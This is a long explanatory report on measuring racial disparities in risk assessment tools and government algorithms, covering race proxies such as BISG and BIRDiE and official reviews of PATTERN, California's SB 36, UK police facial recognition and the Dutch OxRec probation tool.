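An audit of a risk assessment tool may need both self-identified and perceived race. A formula that omits race is not affected by a defendant's appearance, so self-identified race is the natural choice for comparing flag rates. Perceived race is more useful for studying whether judges follow the score, because they can see the defendant.

The choice can change the result considerably. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) studied Michigan child protection investigators, who recommend whether to place a child in foster care and also record the child's race. The researchers linked 220,832 investigations to school records in which families had reported race. The later version by Baron and colleagues reports that investigators had recorded a different race for 8% to 9% of Black and white children,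 listing most of them as "multiracial" or "other".

Researchers comparing Black and white children often drop those two categories. Using the families' answers, Baron and colleagues estimated that investigators placed Black children in foster care 8.3 percentage points more often than white children who faced the same risk of further maltreatment at home. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16 points. About 24% of the gap came from children whom the usual analysis would have dropped. The mislabelled Black children appeared to be at slightly lower risk than other Black children, which does not fit the idea that investigators mislabelled children to hide their harshest decisions. Dropping these records can therefore lead an audit to understate a gap even if nobody meant to conceal it.

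People's own answers about their race can also change. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which an arrest record affected how people identified themselves. An agency that wants to support both kinds of audit should keep the officer's impression and the person's answer in separate fields, with the date of each.

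## Estimating a racial gap when race is not recorded

When case files have no race field, as some don't, or staff often leave it blank, an auditor can estimate each person's race from other details, usually a surname and an address. Researchers call this estimate a race proxy. The most widely used method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed. US financial regulators adopted it because lenders generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on it in a case that cost the car lender Ally $98 million, and Republican staff in the House of Representatives later called the analysis "junk science". Most of the evidence on race proxies still comes from loans, voter files and tax returns rather than courts.

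### How BISG works

BISG starts with the racial makeup of people who share a surname, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, write the formula this way:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = [P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*)] / Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)]

In this formula, *r* is a racial group, *s* is the person's surname and *g* is the area where they live, such as a census tract. P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, taken from census surname tables. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's national population that lives in the area. The denominator sums the same product over every group *r′*, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

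For example, suppose a country has only Black and white residents, and a person there has a surname whose holders are half Black and half white, so P(*r* | *s*) is 0.5 for each race. The person's tract has 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.005% of its white residents. The Black term is 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, and the white term is 0.5 × 0.00005 = 0.000025. The probability that the person is Black is the Black term divided by the sum of both terms, 0.0001 / 0.000125, or 80%.

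If the country had five white people for every Black person, someone with this surname would have an 80% probability of being Black in a tract that is about 44% Black. The surname raises the probability because half the people who have it are Black, compared with a sixth of the population.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, because relatives with the same surname tend to live near each other and the census categories are broad. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census figures have errors too. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues,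 2024), the census often undercounts minority groups, and its surname tables leave out names with fewer than 100 holders.

Xin and colleagues tested a version of BISG that also uses first names. They assigned each of 1,851,858 North Carolina voters the most probable race and compared it with the race the voter had reported.

| Race | Voters who reported it | Share of them with the correct proxy label | Share of people with this proxy label who reported this race |
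|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 20% |

The last column gives the paper's accuracy figures. The proxy looks less accurate in the second-to-last column, because it labelled nearly a third of Black voters white.

### How errors shrink a gap

Suppose a court's files cover 200 defendants from one neighbourhood, half with one surname and half with another. Of those with the first surname, 80% are Black, and of those with the second, 80% are white. The court detains 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, whatever their surname.

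In a hypothetical example, 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants are detained, regardless of surname. Every defendant has one of two surnames, and 80% of those with the first are Black, while 80% of those with the second are white. An auditor without race data labels everyone with the first surname Black and everyone with the second white. The "Black" group's detention rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%, and the "white" group's is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%. The measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of the true 20 because each labeled group includes some people of the other race.

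With two racial groups, and errors that have nothing to do with detention, the general rule is:

measured gap = (share correct in one proxy group + share correct in the other − 1) × true gap

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Counting only the Black and white voters in the North Carolina file, the labels were right for 77% and 89%, so the multiplier is about 0.66 and a 20-point gap would appear as a 13-point gap. An auditor who knew these shares could divide the measured gap by the multiplier. But this works only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, and they usually are related when the formula uses addresses.

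### When errors enlarge a gap

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain why with the example of a lender that serves two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B. An auditor who infers group from neighbourhood, using a 50% cut-off, labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The auditor is then comparing the two neighbourhoods, and measures a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 40.

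The alternative is to weight applicants by their probability of belonging to each group, so each applicant in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 of a person in group B. The next table compares both methods under three approval policies. Chen and colleagues devised the first two. In the second, the lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The third policy swaps those rates between the groups.

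| Approval policy | True gap | Cut-off | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favours B within each neighbourhood | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favours A within each neighbourhood | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Weighting gives the wrong answer only if outcomes differ by race among people with the same proxy information. If the advantaged group also does better than other people in the same neighbourhoods, weighting understates the gap. The cut-off method has this error and a second one, from differences between neighbourhoods, and one can overstate the gap while the other understates it.

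Chen and colleagues then analysed about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. The public file has no surnames, so they used the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract as a proxy. The cut-off method overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. Weighting understated them, since most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic applicants.

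The overstatement also depended on where the researchers set the cut-off. Raising it from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. The error was smaller at 50% because two larger errors happened to offset each other in these data, so the result does not show that 50% is the best choice. An auditor who did not know applicants' true races could not tell whether the errors offset each other elsewhere.

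### Why proxies usually give only a range

No file contains both race and the decision. The court's file lists detentions and the census tables list race, but the only fields they share are surname and address. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that two such sources cannot determine the gap unless the shared fields perfectly predict race or the outcome, or the auditor adds an assumption. Otherwise, the data can only rule out some values of the gap.

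The calculation uses limits that apply to any two overlapping groups. If a share *b* of the people with a given surname and address are Black and a share *d* are detained, the share who are both must lie between these limits:

lowest = the larger of 0 and *b* + *d* − 1

highest = the smaller of *b* and *d*

In the court example, 80 of the 100 people with the first surname are Black and 36 are detained. At most 20 of the 36 can be white, so between 16 and 36 are Black. Of the 100 people with the second surname, 20 are Black and 24 are detained, so between 0 and 20 of the detainees are Black. In all, the court has detained between 16 and 56 of the 100 Black defendants. It has detained 60 people altogether, so the number of white detainees runs from 44 down to 4. The gap in detention rates could be from 28 percentage points against white defendants to 52 percentage points against Black defendants.

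More records would not narrow this range, although they would reduce sampling error. Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges in a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications from white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. They used county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap in approvals, but none could rule out a gap of zero. County and income are weak predictors of race, so surnames would probably have narrowed the ranges somewhat.

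Stronger proxies can give a useful answer, but courts have nothing comparable to the genetic markers used in a second test, on 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Those markers predicted both race and the right dose well. The range of possible gaps showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing formula was less likely to identify Asian patients than others.

Auditors can partly avoid this problem with risk assessment tools, because people with identical inputs get identical flags whatever their race. If an auditor knew the racial makeup of people with each combination of inputs, weighting the flags by that makeup would give the exact gap in flag rates. But census tables do not break down race by number of prior arrests. The method would also fail for false positive rates, because the inputs do not determine who is rearrested.

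### Using surnames to correct the estimate

McCartan and colleagues get a single figure with a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). It adds the assumption that, among people of the same race in the same area, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Any difference in detention rates between surnames must then come from their different racial makeup.

In the court example, let *B* and *W* be the detention rates of Black and white defendants. The two surnames give two equations:

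0.8*B* + 0.2*W* = 36%

0.2*B* + 0.8*W* = 24%

The solution is *B* = 40% and *W* = 20%, which are the true rates. Real data have thousands of surnames and therefore thousands of equations, which no pair of rates will fit exactly. BIRDiE finds the best-fitting rates, keeps them between 0% and 100%, and lets them vary from area to area.

| Method | What it assumes in the court example | Estimated gap |
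|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | The proxy labels are correct | 12 points |
| Weighting | Among people with the same surname, both races have the same detention rate | 7.2 points |
| BIRDiE | Among people of the same race, both surnames have the same detention rate | 20 points |
| Range | Only that the race probabilities are correct | −28 to 52 points |

BIRDiE is correct here because the example satisfies its assumption. But the same files could have come from a court that detains 36% of people with the first surname and 24% of those with the second, regardless of race. The true gap would then be 7.2 points, which weighting would estimate correctly, while BIRDiE's estimate would be nearly three times as large. The auditor has to use knowledge of the court to judge which explanation is more plausible.

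McCartan and colleagues tested the methods on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Black voters were 54.6 points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, assigning each voter their most probable race gave 32.5, and the better of two BIRDiE models gave 48.5. Using smaller areas improved the estimates only slightly. Calibration mattered more. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of people given an 80% probability of being Black are Black.

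The result is strong, but party registration suits the method because the racial gap is very large and election offices do not register people differently because of their names. The researchers also sorted surnames into nine groups by likely origin and found that, within a race, names predicted party only weakly. Adjusting for this changed the average estimate by only one percentage point.

The assumption is riskier in criminal justice because a police officer or judge sees the defendant's name and may react to it. Surnames can also indicate national origin, which could affect detention through immigration holds. An auditor can add surname groups to the model, as McCartan and colleagues did, and check whether the estimate changes. First names are a bigger problem because parents' choices can reflect income and education as well as race.

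Using addresses to infer race can also bias the estimate, for instance if each neighbourhood's cases go to a different courthouse. BIRDiE can estimate separate rates for each area. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, suggest the simpler option of leaving the address out and running an ordinary regression on race probabilities based on surname alone. The estimates are less precise, but a direct effect of location no longer biases them. In a partly simulated test based on Los Angeles mortgages, they also adjusted the starting race probabilities for income, and the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 percentage points with standard weighting to 2.2. All three work for a company, Stratyfy, and the test covered lending in one city.

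*ℓBISG* (2026) reduces the data the proxy needs by starting from lists of names associated with each group instead of full tables of how common each name is in each racial group. It performed as well as standard BISG on Florida and North Carolina voter files. It can also be used where no census surname tables exist, for example with religious groups in Lebanon.

### Regressions that use proxy race

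Auditors often want to compare people who are alike in other ways, so they run a regression with race as one of the variables. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when proxy race replaces recorded race in that regression. They matched each of the North Carolina voters to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The figures below show how much more each group paid per month than white drivers.

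| Group | Reported race | Mixing between groups only | Proxy race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

For the middle column, the researchers assigned each driver the average premium for their reported race, then grouped the drivers by proxy race. This isolates the shrinkage described in the court example. Mislabelled white drivers pull every other group's average towards the white average.

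In the last column, which uses actual premiums, the estimated gap for Black drivers is larger than the true one. The proxy tends to give people the race that predominates in their ZIP code, so a white driver in a mostly Black area is more likely to be labeled Black, and that driver also pays the area's higher premium. After controlling for age, sex, and the area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black drivers was still larger with proxy race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74).

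This dataset probably exaggerates the effect, because the premiums vary only by ZIP code, age and sex. Bail decisions also depend on the charge and the defendant's record, so location should matter less. But location matters a great deal for police stops, since patrols concentrate in particular neighbourhoods. An auditor using proxy race to study stops could easily mistake a difference between places for a difference in how officers treat people in the same place.

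### Racial gaps in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) explains that the IRS has historically selected audits partly with an algorithm that predicts which taxpayers have misreported. A court is in a similar position when neither its risk tool nor its files include race.

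*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated the racial gap as a range, finding that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, a Procedurally Taxing blog post on the 2023 version of the study, puts the difference at 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that the IRS audited roughly 1.2% to 1.6% of Black taxpayers and 0.3% to 0.4% of others.

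A range this narrow requires more than the limits Kallus and colleagues used. One way is to assume only the direction of the errors. If Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same surname and address, weighting gives a minimum for the gap. If people with typically Black surnames and addresses also face more audits than others of their own race, a regression on the race probabilities gives a maximum. In the court example, the range would shrink from between −28 and 52 points to between 7.2 and 20 points. Each assumption is much weaker than requiring the corresponding difference to be zero.

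Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*, Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims in the 2014 data but accounted for 43% of the audits of claimants. A Black claimant was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant, so the number of Black claimants cannot explain the whole gap.

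Elzayn and colleagues traced the gap among claimants largely to the IRS's choice to prioritize catching people who claimed too much in refundable credits, which it pays even to people who owe no tax. If the algorithm instead selected the same number of claimants based on their total unreported tax, a smaller share of audits would fall on Black taxpayers. The IRS would also detect more noncompliance, though audits would cost more on average because more of them would examine business income. Under disparate impact law, this looks like a less discriminatory alternative, and the researchers found it without knowing any taxpayer's race.

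### What changes with arrest records

Nearly every adult with an income files a tax return, but defendants are not a random sample of their neighbourhoods. BISG's 80% probability in the first example is correct for defendants only if Black and white residents are equally likely to face charges. If prosecutors charge Black residents at three times the white rate, the odds that a defendant with that surname and address is Black rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of 92%.

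This can bias even the corrected methods. Suppose the auditor in the court example takes the 80% and 20% figures from the census, but the same threefold difference makes the true shares among defendants 92% and 43%. With true detention rates of 40% and 20%, BIRDiE's two equations would give a gap of 16.5 percentage points instead of the true 20.

McCartan and colleagues recommend replacing the national racial shares with those of the population under study. A court might get these shares from jail totals, if the jail records race accurately. But a single adjustment for a whole county assumes that the racial difference in charging is the same throughout the county. The difference may be much larger in a mostly white suburb than in a mixed city neighbourhood, and correcting for that would require race data from each place, which the auditor doesn't have.

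Addresses may also be missing or out of date. In the tax data that McCartan and colleagues used to study mortgage deductions, about 3.4 million of 17.1 million returns had no usable location, so they estimated race from surname alone. This method is better at identifying Hispanic and Asian people than at telling Black and white Americans apart, because many Black and white families share surnames such as Smith and Williams. Without the tract, the 80% probability in the first example falls back to 50%.

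Addresses are probably not missing at random either. A homeless defendant has no address to give, and a judge may therefore expect them to miss a court date. Dropping these cases would remove people with a high chance of detention. An auditor should report results separately for defendants with and without a usable address, and show how much the overall gap could change under different guesses about those without one.

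BISG estimates the race people report to the census, so it cannot show what race an officer or judge perceived a defendant to be. The corrections were tested on files with hundreds of thousands or millions of people. In a county with 2,000 defendants a year, most surnames may belong to only one or two people, and the estimates would be far less stable.

### Surveys, linked records and third parties

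An agency that can obtain real race data for even some defendants may not need to rely on a proxy alone. The simplest approach is to survey a random sample. If 400 Black and 400 white defendants answered, and the court had detained 40% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in detention rates would run from about 14 to 26 points.

An auditor can get a more precise estimate with half as many interviews by using the survey to check a proxy. Suppose the auditor asks 200 people with each proxy label their race and finds that 80% of the labels are right. Dividing the 12-point gap from a large case file by the multiplier then gives an estimated gap of about 18 to 23 points. This estimate is correct only if the labelling errors are unrelated to detention, so the auditor should interview both detained and released people under each label and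 compare the error rates.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues go further by including the outcome in the proxy. One of their two methods uses a sample with known races to estimate the racial makeup of each combination of area and outcome, such as detained people in one tract. If the sample has nobody from a tract, the method uses census counts. Both methods estimated racial gaps more accurately than existing proxies in tests on home loans and voter files. In a court, it would be hard to get a representative sample, since people in jail may distrust a survey from the system holding them.

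Another option is to link case files to census answers, as researchers did to check the race labels in court and prison records. This requires asking defendants no new questions and covers most of them, though it misses many people without a Social Security number. Federal law limits census answers to statistical uses, so the researchers work in a secure facility and release only totals. A county could learn its racial gap in detention this way but could not remove the linked records from the facility to test a new cut-off.

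A trusted third party could hold race data separately. The court would send it case numbers, scores, decisions and outcomes, and it would return rates for each group without telling the court anyone's race. Xin and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement over uncritical use of proxies, and cite a 2023 report by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that recommended exploring such intermediaries. The third party would still need a source of race data, and it would hold a sensitive file that hackers or other agencies might want. In the European Union it would also need legal permission to process race data.

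| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | Depends on assumptions that the files cannot test | Asks nobody, but creates a guess about each person's race | Low |
| Survey of a sample | Good if most people answer, but imprecise for small groups | Only volunteers disclose their race | Moderate, and recurs with each audit |
| Link to census records | High for people whom researchers can match | Strong, since only totals leave the facility | Low per person, but slow to arrange |
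| Trusted third party | High if most people supply their race | The court never sees race, but one body holds everything | High at first, then low for each audit |

For a single audit of a large court system, a proxy checked against a survey is probably the best value. A state that plans to test its tools every year has more reason to pay for a third party, which could reuse the same race data to test each new version of a tool. A small county can't easily afford either, but it may have few enough defendants to ask all of them their race at their first hearing.

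## Audits that governments and courts have required

A government that orders an audit can also order an agency to record race and hand over its files, so auditors have to guess much less. Some official audits have had excellent race data, while others have had none. Several official audits have led to very little change at the agency involved.

### PATTERN, the federal prison tool

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to build a risk assessment tool for federal prisons, test it every year and publish the results. The tool, PATTERN, adds points for youth, criminal history and misconduct in prison, and subtracts points for completed courses. One scale predicts any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years, and another predicts a new arrest for violence. Each scale has separate versions for men and women.

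A high risk score can delay a prisoner's release. Prisoners with eligible offences earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those rated minimum or low risk on both scales can earn 15. Over 360 days of programmes, that is a difference of 60 days.

The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people released from prison in the year to September 2019. The institute, which is the Justice Department's research arm, hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry it out. An earlier institute review names a different team as the tool's developers. The tool, PATTERN, came into use only in January 2020, so the reviewers calculated everyone's score afterwards from old records. Selective labels are less of a problem here than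 in audits of bail decisions, because everyone in the sample had left prison. But the review excluded people whom another authority, such as immigration enforcement, was waiting to take into custody.

The table gives results for men on the general scale, counting a medium or high rating as a flag.

| Men released in 2018–19 | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
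| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| Flag rate | 38% | 59% | 39% | 65% | 26% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| Precision | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| Rearrest compared with white men who had the same score | | −6.6 points | −4.3 points | +12.5 points | −9.3 points |

The last row shows that PATTERN overpredicts the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian men relative to white men. It underpredicts the risk of Native American men, and 53% of those it rated minimum or low risk had a new arrest or returned to custody.

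Chouldechova's formula helps explain why PATTERN's false positive rate for Black men is 2.1 times the rate for white men. The difference in base rates alone would make it 1.3 times as high. PATTERN's lower precision for Black men multiplies the ratio by another 1.3, and its higher catch rate for them multiplies it by 1.2. For COMPAS in Broward County, base rates alone would have made the ratio 1.7, and the actual ratio was 1.9. Northpointe could therefore defend COMPAS by pointing to base rates, but that defence is much weaker for PATTERN.

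The general scale flagged 21% of Black women and 20% of white women, although about 27% of Black women had a new arrest or returned to custody, compared with 34% of white women. Higher rates of rearrest or return to custody therefore cannot justify flagging Black women slightly more often.

Unlike the general scale, the violence scale underpredicts new arrests for Black men relative to white men. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to have a new arrest for violence than white men with the same violence score. Correcting both scales would lower Black men's general scores and raise their violence scores. The extra credit depends on both scores, so nobody can tell without a simulation whether more Black men would qualify for it.

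Most published comparisons use the last score before release, which understates the gap during the years when people earn credits. The general scale put 55% of white men and 27% of Black men in the two lower risk categories at the first assessment, and 62% and 41% at the last, so the gap narrowed from 28 points to 21.

### Revisions to PATTERN

Officials have revised the tool several times. Early on, they removed two items that they believed made racial disparities worse, according to the National Institute of Justice. The first annual review, in January 2021, found scoring and coding errors, and the Bureau of Prisons adopted a rebuilt version in April 2022. The rebuild neither worsened nor fixed the differences in prediction. The Attorney General also moved the cut-offs on the general scales that month, which reduced the racial gap in ratings but could not make the same score correspond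 to the same risk in every group. The overprediction for Black women grew from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 points a year later.

The Act requires the department to reduce the disparities it finds "to the greatest extent possible". Scoring each race separately might reduce them, but would invite strict scrutiny. The Bureau of Prisons is instead working with a programme at the University of California, Berkeley, on a version of the tool that would predict new convictions. This would exclude arrests that did not lead to a conviction, although convictions also depend on whom prosecutors choose to charge. In 2024 the reviewers did not know when the conviction data would be ready.

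### State laws in California and Idaho

California's SB 36, passed in 2019, applies to the tools that counties use before trial. Each pretrial agency had to validate its tool by July 2021 and must revalidate it at least every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*. The validation must cover "any disparate effect or bias" by gender, race or ethnicity, and the California Legislature's *SB 36* requires the agency to use its own most recent data if it has any. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, must also publish an annual report that includes release rates by race, according to the enacted text of *SB36* (2019).

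Testing each county separately makes sense because the same score can indicate different levels of risk in different places. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), a group of US computer scientists, point out in *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input* that a released defendant who scores 6 on the Public Safety Assessment is twice as likely to have a new arrest in San Francisco as in Kentucky or Kansas. A San Francisco judge who relied on Kentucky's figures would badly underestimate the risk.

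Some counties are too small to test. The Judicial Council of California (2024) lists Sierra and Los Angeles among the counties using the Public Safety Assessment. Sierra has only about 3,200 residents, so it probably has too few defendants for an audit to detect even a wide racial gap. The law lets such a county borrow data from a similar one in California. That may be good enough for checking whether the tool predicts accurately, but any racial gap in the borrowed data reflects the other county's policing.

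SB 36 has made a lot of material public, including Fresno County's validation report. However, agencies can validate their own tools or work with the Judicial Council, so the law does not guarantee an outside auditor. It also sets no limit on racial gaps and does not say what an agency must do about them. In its 2023 report to the legislature, *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing*, the Judicial Council was still asking for resources to combine data from different justice agencies and to study possible adjustments to the tools.

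Idaho's 2019 law opens the records used to build and validate a pretrial tool to public inspection, auditing and testing, but it doesn't require anyone to carry out an audit. Defendants can see the calculations behind their own scores, and a vendor cannot use trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. The original bill would have barred the use of a tool until testing showed it to be free of bias, but legislators removed that requirement.

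Idaho probably loses little predictive accuracy by being open about its tools. Bliss and colleagues report that the Public Safety Assessment, whose formula is public, ranks defendants about as well as COMPAS, whose weights are secret. They would bar secret formulas from decisions about detention, sentencing and parole, and would require independent audits in the rules for buying a tool.

### Federal agencies' own AI

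Separate rules cover US federal agencies' own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced the Biden administration's rules with memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum classifies AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. It lists many law enforcement uses as presumptively high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals and crime forecasts.

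A 2025 memorandum requires federal agencies to test a high-impact system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless a senior official granted a waiver. Earlier rules had also told agencies to check whether performance differed significantly between demographic groups and to reduce any resulting discrimination. The 2025 memorandum dropped that instruction, so an agency could complete its tests without comparing results by race. Neither version applied to state courts or city police, who make most of the decisions in this field.

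### *Ewert v. Canada*

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five psychological and risk assessments that the federal prison service used, including a psychopathy checklist and the Static-99, which scores men convicted of sexual offences. He argued that nobody had shown these tools to work for Indigenous people. The results could affect his security level and his chance of parole.

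The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for him in 2018, seven to two. A federal statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The Court held that the service broke this statute by continuing to use the tools without finding out whether concerns it had known about since 2000 were justified.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had not proved that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The statutory ruling is more useful to anyone seeking an audit, because the court counted the lack of research against the government, whereas *McCleskey* and *Armstrong* put the burden on the defendant.

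The Court declared that the service had failed in its duty but did not order it to stop using the tools. It left the service to do the research, and to change or abandon a tool if the results required it. The service has since brought in university researchers to work on assessments designed for Indigenous people. In 2022, four years after the judgment, Canada's Auditor General reported that Indigenous and Black men were being sent to maximum-security prisons at about twice the rate of other men. Staff were also overriding minimum-security ratings more often for Indigenous prisoners, a disparity that a better tool would not fix.

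### Facial recognition in the United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police for using cameras to scan faces in the street and compare them with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its duty under the Act because it had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

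There was no evidence that the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused to describe its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found the refusal understandable but said it did not excuse the police, who could not delegate their duty to a supplier. The ruling obliges a police force to investigate possible bias but sets no maximum acceptable difference between groups.

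South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory, a government-owned measurement institute, test their systems, as *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* describes. The laboratory's most striking results by ethnicity, published in December 2025, concern a different system, which compares images from sources such as CCTV and phones with custody photographs on the Police National Database. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

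| People in the test | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In the test, searches for people who were not in the database returned a wrong match more than 100 times as often for Black people as for white people. Almost all of the false matches of Black people were of women, which an audit that broke the results down only by race would have missed.

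These figures are easier to interpret than most in this field because the testers knew who was in each photograph, so neither unequal policing nor different base rates could explain the gap. However, the tests used a lower setting, at which the software accepts weaker resemblances. A stricter setting gives fewer false matches but also fewer leads.

Police leaders had known of the bias since September 2024, DESIblitz reports. Wilding and Boffey found in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular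 contact with the Home Office and police. The *Bridges* judgment made forces look for bias but did much less to make them act on it.

After the results came out, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect bias. When errors are this rare, a tester would need roughly 2,700 searches per group for an 80% chance of detecting even a tenfold difference in error rates, such as 0.04% versus 0.4%.

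The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to review the technology, as Eastern Eye reported. The inspectors published their findings in November 2026. They said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the *Guardian*'s account. Either the replacement was not yet in full use or it had not solved the problem. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some searched with blurred photographs or ones showing several faces. A laboratory test with good photographs would not reveal either mistake.

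A week earlier, the government had promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

### The Dutch probation tool

The most damaging official review so far came from the Netherlands, although it did not measure a racial gap. Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on a person's risk of reoffending. From 2018 they used OxRec, an Oxford University tool that turns 13 facts about a person into a probability of reoffending and a rating of low, medium or high. They used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the tool in 2025 and published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") in 2026.

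The inspectors read the program's code and found errors that had been there from the start. Programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people outside prison, and had entered the wrong weight for drug problems. The inspectors estimated that these errors, together with flaws in how the probation service had adapted the tool, put about 21% of general reoffending scores in the wrong category, two-thirds of them too low. The estimate comes from simulating the possible combinations of answers, so the share among real cases may differ.

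None of the usual audit measures would have identified the swap. An auditor comparing scores with later convictions would have seen poor predictions and might have blamed the Swedish data Oxford had used to build the tool. Those data were also a problem. The tool ranked people less accurately in the Netherlands (an AUC of 68%, against 75% in Sweden), and the service had changed the definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs. For instance, someone doing voluntary work counted as employed.

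OxRec originally asked whether a person had a migrant background. The Dutch service removed the question, and everyone instead received 30.75% of the points for being a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migrant background. This is almost exactly Yang and Dobbie's colorblinding-inputs model. The inspectors treated it as an error and said the right way to drop an input is to retrain the model without it. Retraining should improve individual predictions, but by Yang and Dobbie's reasoning it would also shift some of the weight of migrant background onto neighbourhood and income.

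Those two inputs also worried the inspectors. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. It permits them only under strict conditions, including that an agency show that they substantially improve the tool and that no reasonable alternative exists. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck had warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changed a person's probability by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The inspectors countered that an input with so little effect could hardly improve the tool substantially.

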